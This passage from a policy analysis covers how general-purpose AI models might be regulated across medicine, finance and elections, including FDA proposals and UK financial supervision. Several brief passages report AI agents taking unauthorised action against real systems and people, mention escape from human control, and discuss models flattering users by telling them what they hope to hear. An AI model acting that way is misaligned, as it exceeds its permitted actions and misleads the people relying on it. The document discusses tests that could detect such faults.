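This advice works well for most of the running example, because the three faults call for different standards. A medical regulator has to decide how many people a symptom checker may send to hospital needlessly to catch one more heart attack. A financial supervisor can recognise an unfair loan only by comparing it with what similar borrowers received. A registration deadline is a fact, though it varies by place and election. No single test of the model would cover all three. The risk chain also allows cheaper repairs than retraining the model. The health company could print the emergency number above every answer, the bank could have an officer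 check any unusually expensive loan, and the election office could make its assistant copy deadlines from the official calendar.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for a single regulator of models alongside the existing regulators of uses. His main argument is that developers can act on rules that other businesses can't. For example, if the government wants models to resist jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick them out of their safeguards, it can ask a few developers once instead of asking thousands of businesses that have neither the expertise nor the means. Ritchie compares this with cars, where governments regulate both driving and seat belts.

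He adds that some harms come from the model itself, so only its developer can prevent them. His examples are models that start sexual conversations with children, help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, or escape human control. Escape from human control is less remote than it was. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten test runs, AISI recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. A supervisor looking only at a hospital's symptom checker or a bank's loan adviser would probably not have noticed this tendency.

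Ritchie's argument is strongest in the example if the model tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The man with chest pain hopes it is indigestion, and the late voter hopes there is still time. The health company and the election office would each have to discover this tendency separately, and neither could train it out of the model. An examiner could test for it without medical knowledge by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the hoped-for answer included, and counting how often the model's answer changed.

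That rule would not necessarily help borrowers in poor districts, whose loans may be expensive for reasons unrelated to flattery. One regulator can run the test for everybody, but it would also have to decide how many changed answers are too many, and that depends on the use. Someone writing a children's story may be glad of an agreeable model, while a symptom checker should hardly ever change its advice because the patient is hopeful.

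So Wang and colleagues are more convincing about harms that vary with the setting, and Ritchie is more convincing about abilities that are dangerous whoever uses them and defects that only a developer can fix. Ritchie's proposal becomes riskier where he asks for "minimum standards of reliability", because a regulator would have to decide what a model should be reliable for, and that would soon lead it into medical questions such as heart attacks.

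Some people think AISI already does the job, but Ritchie replies that it can detect a danger and has no power to respond. Others fear that developers would be less open with AISI if a regulator might use its findings against them. Ritchie takes this more seriously, and would keep the two bodies separate with strict limits on what they share. He notes that AISI already has a reputation for not passing confidential information to the CMA or Ofcom. But if AISI happened to find that a model was too reassuring about chest pain, the same limits could keep the medical regulator from hearing of it, putting patients at risk.

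### Twenty jurisdictions and the question of access

Many governments without a leading developer have made the same choice as Britain. Using data to 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions' provisions on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning certain practices and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The bans apply to uses of a system nearly four times as often as to its capabilities.

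Existing duties fall mainly on platforms, on organisations that buy or deploy AI, and on firms already under supervision. The regulators in charge of these duties already oversaw those organisations for other reasons. The findings suggest that sectoral systems seldom reach the developer. They don't show that a model-level law would have worked better, because almost no such laws exist outside the EU for comparison.

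The study is also relevant to the British government's reasons for waiting. Schwab and colleagues describe the analyst Anton Leicht's view that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. If he is right, a plan that depends on first reaching an international agreement may be delayed for a long time. Leicht concludes that countries like these should govern how people deploy models. Schwab and colleagues think such countries can close many gaps in their own law before anyone agrees which abilities to prohibit.

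Whether Reynolds is right to fear losing access probably depends on what a law would require. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply fuller documents where the law requires them, because the paperwork is cheap compared with the model. By that reasoning, a British duty to report incidents or hand over test results would give a developer little reason to leave, though a duty to change the model itself might give it more.

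Ritchie argues that a regulator would strengthen Britain's bargaining position, since the regulator would not have to block any model Britain wants. He concedes that a virus made with an American model would not stop at the British border, and that Britain might then want the best model to help find a cure. But he thinks that for many dangers attack is easier than defence, so access to the best models helps less than it seems. He also notes that a decision in Washington once cut off Britain's access, even though Britain had not passed any law.

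### The American review

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up the voluntary American review. The review focuses on cyber capability, meaning how much a model could help someone break into computer systems. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order lets developers give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, but they don't need a licence to release them.

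On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Ritchie describes the order as a block on non-Americans using Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods or technology abroad, but American rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that can't tell which of its users are American may therefore have to stop serving everyone.

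Export controls thus gave the government the veto that the executive order had left out. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, much as Londoño did for the Cato Institute. The government doesn't always need an export order. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A developer will take such a request seriously when a competitor has just lost its best products for nearly three weeks.

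### Does a security review stay a security review?

The US government gained a stronger power over models within weeks, but it did not obviously start looking for different dangers. The known disputes were about security. This is partly because the power comes from export control law, and Congress granted it for national security and foreign policy, so the Commerce Department could not easily use it against a model that gave poor advice about chest pain.

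However, outsiders cannot check how far the review goes. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If officials had begun asking developers about medical advice or election questions, the public might not know. Officials could also widen their requests without any change to the executive order, since the arrangement is voluntary and a developer may agree to extra questions to stay on good terms with them. The evidence so far suggests that a review limited to one hazard can quickly gain force, but nobody has shown that this one has expanded to new subjects.

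Pressure to regulate more subjects comes from outside the government. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. Their main reason was catastrophic risk, but they also complained of products that endanger users and said that safety rules for children's use of chatbots deserved attention. Congress could easily satisfy such a coalition by giving one agency all of these jobs. It could also pass the children's rules separately and leave the model agency with its audits.

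### Proposals for a permanent body

One proposal for replacing the current review is a body run by the AI industry under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its member stockbrokers, examines them and fines them under the SEC's supervision. Such a body would have power only over its members, so if only developers had to join, it could not directly regulate hospitals or banks that use their models. The members would have reason to resist new subjects, but also to keep the tests on existing ones easy. Congress would have to write the list of dangers itself, because securities law is about investors and markets. Courts would probably interpret a phrase such as "public interest" according to that purpose, as the Supreme Court did with the purposes of the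 energy statutes in the NAACP case.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Bodies that only write standards usually cannot stop a sale, which limits the harm they can do if they move into medicine. Their standards can still become compulsory if a statute, an insurer or a government buyer refers to them. A certificate that a model resists misuse by hackers might then become a condition for selling a symptom checker, even though it would not cover medical advice.

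Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, favours a commission, whose reach would depend on its statute. Commissions commonly make rules by a public vote of their members, so people could see an attempt to move into lending or elections, and a dissenting member could object in writing. Another option is a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman. Task forces ordinarily borrow the powers of the agencies that join them, and whoever appoints them can change their instructions quickly. They are therefore better suited to getting officials to talk to each other than to setting a lasting limit on a regulator's reach.

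Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, object that a body that measures only security dangers will lack public trust. Their objection goes against much of the case for limiting the body to those dangers. People who encounter AI as patients, borrowers and parents may not be reassured that a model passed a hacking test. British opinion points in a similar direction. Ritchie cites polls in which 85% of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and respondents could have taken "safe" to mean many things.

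But a broader mandate would win trust only if the body were good at the additional work. If an agency of security specialists approved a bad symptom checker, it would also lose public confidence, perhaps deservedly. Publishing who is responsible for overseeing medical advice, lending and elections would meet some of the objection without giving the security body more to do. This assumes that someone is responsible for each area, and in the United States that is often a state government.

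### Would a federal override spare the states' rules?

American states license doctors, regulate insurers and run elections. Congress can override state laws, and proposals to do so for AI have differed on which state laws they would preserve. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

The ban had no general exception for medicine, insurance or elections. It spared general laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. A state could still have required every lender to explain a refusal, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. A law requiring AI symptom checkers to refer users with chest pain to a person would probably have been unenforceable, because it applied only to AI. States would have kept their old rules on medicine but lost many of the new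 ones, with no federal rule to replace them.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. He told them to exempt certain subjects, including child safety and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. That last exception would probably protect a state's rules for a voter assistant run by its election office, but it would not protect rules on AI-made campaign advertisements, which private campaigns produce. The order did not list medicine or insurance among the exceptions.

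Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law does not displace a state's regulation of the insurance business unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. If Congress overrode state AI laws in general terms, a state could argue that its rules on AI in insurance pricing survived. States have no equivalent protection for their rules on medicine.

The Senate was still working on a federal framework in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. That would leave state rules on medicine, finance and elections in place. Congress could instead override only state rules on models, such as California's SB 53, and let states keep their rules on uses. This would match the division Ritchie wants, but courts would have to decide which kind of rule each one was. For example, if a state required every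 chatbot to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, the developer would call that a rule on models, while the state would call it a rule on medicine.

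## Who oversees a general model used in medicine?

In the United States, the FDA decides which medical products companies may sell, and the states decide who may practise medicine. General-purpose models fit neither arrangement well. Their developers don't sell them for a medical purpose, so they fall outside FDA oversight, yet they can question a patient and suggest a diagnosis, work that states reserve for licensed people. In August 2026 the FDA described how it might regulate medical products that run on these models. It would examine the finished product rather than the model alone, so it would still have no medical product to examine when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain.

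### Products and practitioners

Under federal law a product is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA judges this intent by outward evidence, starting with labels and advertisements, but it may also consider how the company designed and sells the product. A disclaimer therefore does little for a company whose advertisements all promote medical use. Since 2021 the FDA's rules have also made clear that an approved product does not gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it in some other way.

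Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never reviewed, which is called off-label prescribing. Many prescribe propranolol, a blood pressure drug, for stage fright. This is legal because the FDA allowed the drug onto the market and the state licensed the doctor to decide who should take it. The manufacturer, though, generally may not promote the drug for stage fright until the FDA has reviewed that use. If the prescription harms a patient, a state medical board or a malpractice court judges the doctor.

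In *Buckman*, a 2001 case about bone screws, the U.S. Supreme Court called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's task of regulating products without directly interfering in medicine. Congress had already barred the FDA from limiting how a practitioner uses a legally sold device on a patient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has chosen to follow a similar principle with radioactive drugs.

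This protection for doctors can force a regulator to either ban a product outright or allow every use of it. In 2020 the FDA banned electric shock devices that a Massachusetts school used to stop disabled residents from injuring themselves or others. It left similar devices legal for other purposes, such as helping people quit smoking. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, reasoning that the FDA could ban a device outright but not for a single purpose, because that interfered with doctors' judgement. Congress changed the law the following year to allow such bans. If a legislature copied the original protection into an AI statute, the agency overseeing AI models might have to block a model for everybody to stop hospitals from using it for one dangerous purpose.

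### Software that stays outside device law

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including clinical decision support, which gives doctors information or recommendations about a patient. To be excluded, this software must deal with medical information, offer its recommendations to a health care professional, and not analyse medical images or signals from the body. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

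The FDA relaxed its approach in guidance issued in January 2026, the current version of which is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency had previously treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, such software is still technically a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules against it if it meets the other conditions. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the concession covers a single "clinically appropriate" recommendation. Courts seldom interfere when the FDA declines to enforce a rule, following a 1980s case about execution drugs.

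It is unclear how well a language model can meet the condition on independent review. The model can give persuasive reasons for its answer, but they may have little to do with how it reached that answer. A doctor who has time can still compare those reasons with clinical guidelines.

The exclusion covers only software for professionals. The health company could perhaps stay outside device law by selling its symptom checker to emergency doctors as a tool that shows its reasons, but the same software would be a device if the company sold it to the man with chest pain.

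The other important exemption is for wellness products, and the FDA updated it in January too, in *General Wellness* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* separates two groups of low-risk software. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not a device. If the maker also claims that healthy habits can reduce the risk of certain chronic conditions, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules.

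MedTech Dive, a trade publication, gives the example of Dexcom, a glucose sensor maker that in 2024 added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations. Dexcom held that the feature was exempt from review before sale. A symptom checker can't use this exemption to handle chest pain, because working out whether somebody is having a heart attack is diagnosis.

### When a chatbot does a doctor's work

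A developer that sells a general chatbot makes no medical claim, so the FDA has no medical product to regulate. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers them one of the more dangerous applications of generative AI for health. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health.

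The FDA could try to cover chatbots by interpreting intended use more broadly. A developer that trains its model on medical questions and publishes its scores on medical tests shows some outward evidence of a medical purpose. The 2021 rule would not clearly protect the developer, since that rule concerns how doctors use products already legally sold as medical products. But officials would then need a reason to leave out search engines and encyclopedias, which also answer medical questions. The FDA would also become a regulator of general-purpose models, which most people use for something other than medicine, without a vote in Congress.

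State licensing laws seem a better fit for a chatbot that behaves like a doctor, but they are designed for people who have trained for years and can lose the right to work. The laws typically treat diagnosing and prescribing as the practice of medicine and forbid both to people without a licence. A medical board cannot question a chatbot about a patient or suspend it, and accusing a developer of practising medicine would be a new step for a board.

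Since January 2026, California law has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed professional is providing the care. Illinois went further in 2025 and prohibited AI from providing therapy. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for American doctors, wants a rule like California's. According to Awesome Capital's *AMA urges federal oversight of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a trade press report, the AMA also wants chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to be barred from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review. Rules about titles are easy to enforce, but a chatbot that discloses that it is AI can still give dangerous advice, such as telling a man with a heart attack to lie down.

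Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, a health AI company whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers around 190 common drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the software handles that class alone. Utah could allow this because the state decides who may prescribe, and its AI office can relax state rules for a trial. Utah can't relax federal device law, so the FDA could still decide that software which judges whether a patient should stay on a drug is a medical device.

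Under the Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, an AI system could prescribe drugs only if the state had authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Each regulator could block the system on grounds within its own field, without needing any power over the model inside it.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI. After the August paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports that the agency cleared a language-model product from the company UpDoc in December 2025. Both accounts may be accurate. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as conversational but governed by a fixed protocol, so the FDA may not count it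 as a generative AI device.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public for advice on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The paper is not guidance, and companies have no duty to follow it. Michelle Tarver, the FDA's head of devices, hopes the resulting approach can be a model for other countries.

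The paper proposes a grid for judging how risky a product is. One axis is the activity of the software. It may only inform the user, direct the user to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is the harm that would follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. The FDA would ask for more evidence as risk rises on either axis. Innolitics reports several of the agency's examples:

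| What the software does | Less harm if it is wrong | More harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

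The FDA would judge an answer by what it does, however politely it is worded. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation may also start with general information about heartburn and end with an instruction to stay at home, so the agency is considering how to judge long exchanges.

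According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise bad advice. The agency would count harm from false alarms as well as from missed illnesses. A symptom checker could pass any test for missed heart attacks by sending everyone to hospital, but that would crowd emergency departments and frighten people who only had indigestion.

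The grid does not help a company find out whether its software is a device, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the agency's three existing classes of device, and warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance followed years later.

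### Testing software as if it were a doctor

Device reviewers usually test software on a representative sample of possible user inputs, which is impractical for a product that accepts any question in any wording. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) describes the FDA's alternative, inspired by how the medical profession assesses doctors. Examiners test medical students on a range of abilities, rather than on every patient they will meet, and then supervise their work with real patients.

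The equivalent for software would begin with benchmarking, or running the finished product through large sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the FDA might test, depending on the product. They include noticing an emergency, staying within the product's purpose when a user pushes it to go further, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for people with different dialects. The emergency test would include checking whether the product reassures users too readily. A model that tends to tell users what they hope to hear would do badly on it, so the health company would find the fault before patients did.

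The next step would be clinical confirmation, because good test scores may not carry over to a clinic. The company could run the product on past patients' data or have actors play patients. It could also use a shadow deployment, in which the product works alongside a clinic's staff, who never see its answers. Clinicians could also judge its answers on real cases. The riskiest products might need a full study with patients, but the FDA does not expect to require one every time. Where no single answer is right, the FDA might compare the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

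The median clinician misses some heart attacks, so if the FDA held a symptom checker to that standard, it would be deciding how many misses are acceptable. Unlike an agency that reviews AI models, the FDA employs doctors and makes such decisions for other devices.

The agency also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because monitoring continues after the model changes, whereas a study before launch covers only one version. The firm's customers would also save money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful because the FDA has offered a similar arrangement for other devices and, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

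In a letter about an earlier FDA consultation, the American Hospital Association warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and equipment to manage complex AI, the magazine 24x7 reported. If the FDA relied on hospitals to monitor AI for failures, it would probably learn least about failures in the places with the fewest doctors to correct the software.

### The model inside the device

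The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper Eglovitch quotes. This is sensible because the health company's instructions, safeguards and choice of users all affect the answers. It also keeps the agency within its legal authority, since a general-purpose model with no medical purpose is not a medical device.

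But the company that makes the device may know little about the model. The model's developer decides which questions the model refuses and when a new version replaces the old one, and it treats much of the other information about the model as a trade secret. So the FDA has proposed a voluntary file, the Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the developer would give confidential information directly to the FDA. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then cite the file in its own application without reading it.

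Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive with how the FDA handles the gel capsules around drugs. A capsule manufacturer may not want to tell drug companies its recipe, but the FDA has to know what is in the capsule. According to Hall Render, a file on a model might describe its architecture, where its training data came from, its known failures, its results on medical tests for different groups of patients, and any commitment to announce updates. One file could serve every device maker that uses the model.

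The file would not clear the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA would therefore learn about general-purpose models without gaining control over them, and a developer could not honestly advertise its file as an approval.

The scheme is weak because it is voluntary. Innolitics quotes the FDA's acknowledgement that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical customers may be a small part of a large developer's business, and promising to announce every update could be a nuisance. A developer that wanted hospital customers might file anyway if device makers began to favor suppliers that had filed, but other developers would not have to.

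Updates are the harder problem, since they may change the symptom checker's answers even though the health company has done nothing. Device makers can already get permission in advance for certain changes by describing them in a predetermined change control plan, but a company can hardly describe a change that another firm hasn't yet made. It could repeat its tests after each update, and Innolitics has suggested running them every night to catch changes that the supplier did not announce. The health company could also insist on a contract that keeps it on one version, though a small company might not have the bargaining power to get one.

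### Who may judge competence?

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. Some of the sharpest criticism concerns the word "competency". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the agency should test whether a device can do particular tasks under defined conditions, because a broad finding of competence would suggest humanlike abilities that the software lacks. The Chamber, which represents both device makers and model developers, likes the two-axis grid as a guide to managing risk. But it fears that officials will use the grid to classify devices unofficially, and that companies will then design products to fall just short of the next category instead of making them safer.

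The Chamber also objects to treating every product for patients as riskier. A tool that helps someone prepare questions for an appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing their medication today. That is a good point, but it doesn't apply to the symptom checker, whose users may act on its advice within minutes.

Some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and foresee confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA deliberately left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing procedures, but the ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

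The answer probably depends on what a product may do once it passes the FDA's tests. An American medical licence is so broad that a psychiatrist may legally perform surgery, although no sensible hospital would allow it. If passing the tests gave software similar freedom to handle any medical problem, the FDA would be licensing a practitioner, and the states could fairly object. If the product may only do what its maker claims, the tests are evidence that it works, which the FDA has long required. The paper leans towards the narrower approach, because the tests would depend on the intended use. However, companies will want claims as broad as their models' abilities, and a product with a claim such as "answers health questions of all kinds" would be hard to distinguish from an unlicensed general practitioner.

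Doctors' organisations mostly want to know who will be responsible. The AMA has called for oversight that depends on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Few people would oppose those goals, and its earlier request for clarity about which AI products are devices is more useful. The Chamber wants that clarity too. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for how these products perform, because they are best equipped to evaluate them.

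That argument is convincing for a hospital that buys a finished product, but it is less clear which technology company should be responsible. Under the FDA's proposal, the health company would be responsible for the whole symptom checker, including faults that only the model's developer can fix.

### The symptom checker without a medical label

Suppose the man with chest pain types his symptoms into the developer's general chatbot. The developer has never advertised the chatbot for medical use. It tells him that the pain is probably indigestion and that he should lie down.

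The chatbot is not a device, so the FDA's rules do not apply to the answer. The exemptions for wellness and decision support and the FDA's proposed tests for over-reassurance are therefore irrelevant. The state medical board has no doctor to discipline. The model agency did not test for bad medical advice, and European Union device law would not help him either. His family could sue the developer, or a state might accuse it of misleading consumers, but only after the harm.

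If the developer then advertised that the chatbot could tell users when to see a doctor, that would be strong evidence of a medical purpose. Under its usual policy for software with several functions, the FDA reviews the medical function and considers how the others affect it. That works for a phone app that includes a heart monitor. In a chatbot, the same model writes poems and assesses chest pain, so the agency would find it hard to examine one function without examining the whole model.

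### The symptom checker as a medical product

Suppose the health company sells a symptom checker that runs on the same model and advertises that the checker can tell users whether they need urgent care. The checker is a device. It can't qualify as decision support because patients use it, and it isn't a wellness product because it diagnoses. On the FDA's grid, it falls where software directs people to act and a wrong answer could kill them.

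Under the August proposal, the company would have to show that the finished product recognises a possible heart attack, gives the same advice when the patient is hopeful, and doesn't refer every patient to hospital. It might have to run the product silently alongside nurses who answer a telephone advice line and compare the results. If the model's developer had submitted a master file, FDA reviewers could look up the model's known failures in it. The company would also need a plan for when the developer released a new version of the model.

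If a patient died after following the product's advice, the company would have to report the death to the FDA. The FDA could order the product off the market but could not order the developer to retrain the model. The family's ability to sue the company under state law would depend partly on whether the FDA had fully approved the product, as it had the catheter in *Riegel*.

State regulators would become involved if a doctor used the product. For example, a clinic might use it for children although the company had tested it only on adults. The FDA generally leaves such off-label use to the doctor, and the state medical board would judge whether it was reasonable. The FDA could still act against a company that encouraged the practice.

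The tests, monitoring and agreements with the developer cost money. The company would have to recover that money while competing with a free chatbot that may give the same advice and that no medical regulator has examined.

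## Who oversees a general model used in finance?

Financial supervisors mostly regulate firms. A bank is responsible for what it sells, including an AI loan adviser built on another company's model. But the bank may be unable to see or repair a fault in that model, which gives its supervisor a reason to examine the developer. When people ask a chatbot financial questions directly, there may be no licensed firm involved, and the supervisor has to decide whether the developer needs a licence. In both cases, a financial supervisor ends up looking at a model that people mostly use for other things.

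### The bank answers for its software

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, applies this principle to AI without a special rule. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a regulated business and its senior managers stay accountable whether the business built or bought the AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named person must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank whose adviser overcharges people from poor districts can't escape either rule by blaming its supplier.

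American bank supervisors have written more about the models themselves. From 2011 their main document was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on "model risk", meaning the risk of losses and bad decisions when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other federal bank regulators issued the new text jointly with the Federal Reserve, and one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, sent it to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

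The guidance describes how a bank should check a model. Staff examine its design, including its assumptions and choice of data. They compare its predictions with what happened, as an examiner would with a credit-scoring program. After launch, they watch for changes in customers or markets that make it less accurate. The people checking the model should be independent of its builders and have enough standing to force changes. The bank should do the same checks on a model it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

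If applied to a general-purpose model, these principles would lead banks to question its developer closely about training data and known weaknesses. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models makes a bank unsafe or leads it to break the law.

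According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks' generative tools are still subject to supervision because the general expectations on risk management and governance apply to them. The firm also notes that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. An opinion piece in American Banker criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own.

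There is a fair reason for the omission, since the guidance covers methods that produce quantitative estimates and a chatbot's paragraph about loans is not such an estimate. However, a bank can count which loans its chatbot recommends, to whom and at what price, so it could use the old method on the finished chatbot while knowing little about the language model inside. The footnote leaves that decision to the bank, and the supervisors' advice does not cover the part of the system that banks understand least.

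### Examining the supplier

In late 2025 the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July 2026, found that many firms expect to remain responsible for outcomes but can see little of the models they buy and have little control over them. Supervisors in several places can examine a bank's model supplier directly.

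Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American bank regulators may examine certain work that a bank hires another company to do, as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. Congress had cheque sorting and bookkeeping in mind, but the Act's list of services ends with "similar functions", so a regulator could argue that it covers a model that talks to loan applicants.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They look at how many firms depend on a supplier, what would happen if it failed, and how easily its customers could replace it. One of the three then becomes the critical supplier's lead overseer, which can demand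 documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier.

The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 companies included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop models, but they are on the list because so many financial firms depend on their cloud services. A bank often rents a model through one of these clouds, so an overseer could examine the service that delivers the model without learning much about the company that trained it.

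Britain's version, the critical third parties regime, took effect in January 2025. The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and that month the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Mills notes that the regime is technology-neutral, so a model developer could be designated.

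Both regimes are close to the mandate limited to hazards that would suit an agency reviewing AI models. Overseers look for outages, security failures and excessive dependence on one company, but they aren't tasked with checking whether a model treats borrowers fairly. Inspections would barely affect the developer's other customers, and might even benefit them by improving security.

Mills describes a subtler danger that would be harder to contain in this way. If many lenders use similar models to judge applicants, they may all withdraw from the same group of customers at once, or worsen a downturn by tightening credit together. Each bank could test its own lending carefully and miss the pattern. To find it, a supervisor would have to compare decisions across firms and then perhaps examine how the shared model behaves. That would extend its review from resilience to the model's judgement,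 though only about credit.

### Asking a chatbot about money

In Britain a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to carry on certain activities as a business, such as advising on investments or arranging a mortgage. The Treasury defines these activities, and the FCA can recommend changes. People in the industry call the boundary around them the perimeter. The rule depends on the activity, so in Mills's account it applies to a bank, a technology firm or "even a dentist".

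Most of the difficulty with chatbots comes from the definition of advice. Telling somebody that a fund spreads risk across many companies is guidance, which anyone may give. Telling her to move her savings into a particular fund because of her age and debts is a personal recommendation, which requires authorisation. Since 2026 regulated firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for a group of people with something in common, such as too much money in cash. A chatbot can go beyond targeted support and make a personal recommendation, even if its provider is not authorised, because users volunteer personal details.

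Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts for the Review in April 2026. Of those who managed their own money in some way, 16% used AI to help. The share was 20% among people reviewing investments, 17% among people managing debt, and 7% among people managing bills and subscriptions. One in five of those who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. Of all respondents, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed.

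The survey also asked what would happen if a general-purpose tool's financial advice went wrong. Only 40% knew that there is no formal route to recourse. The rest didn't know or thought that some protection existed. These answers suggest that many people cannot tell when they have left the protected part of the market. They are not evidence of losses, however, and the Review includes few measurements of actual harm.

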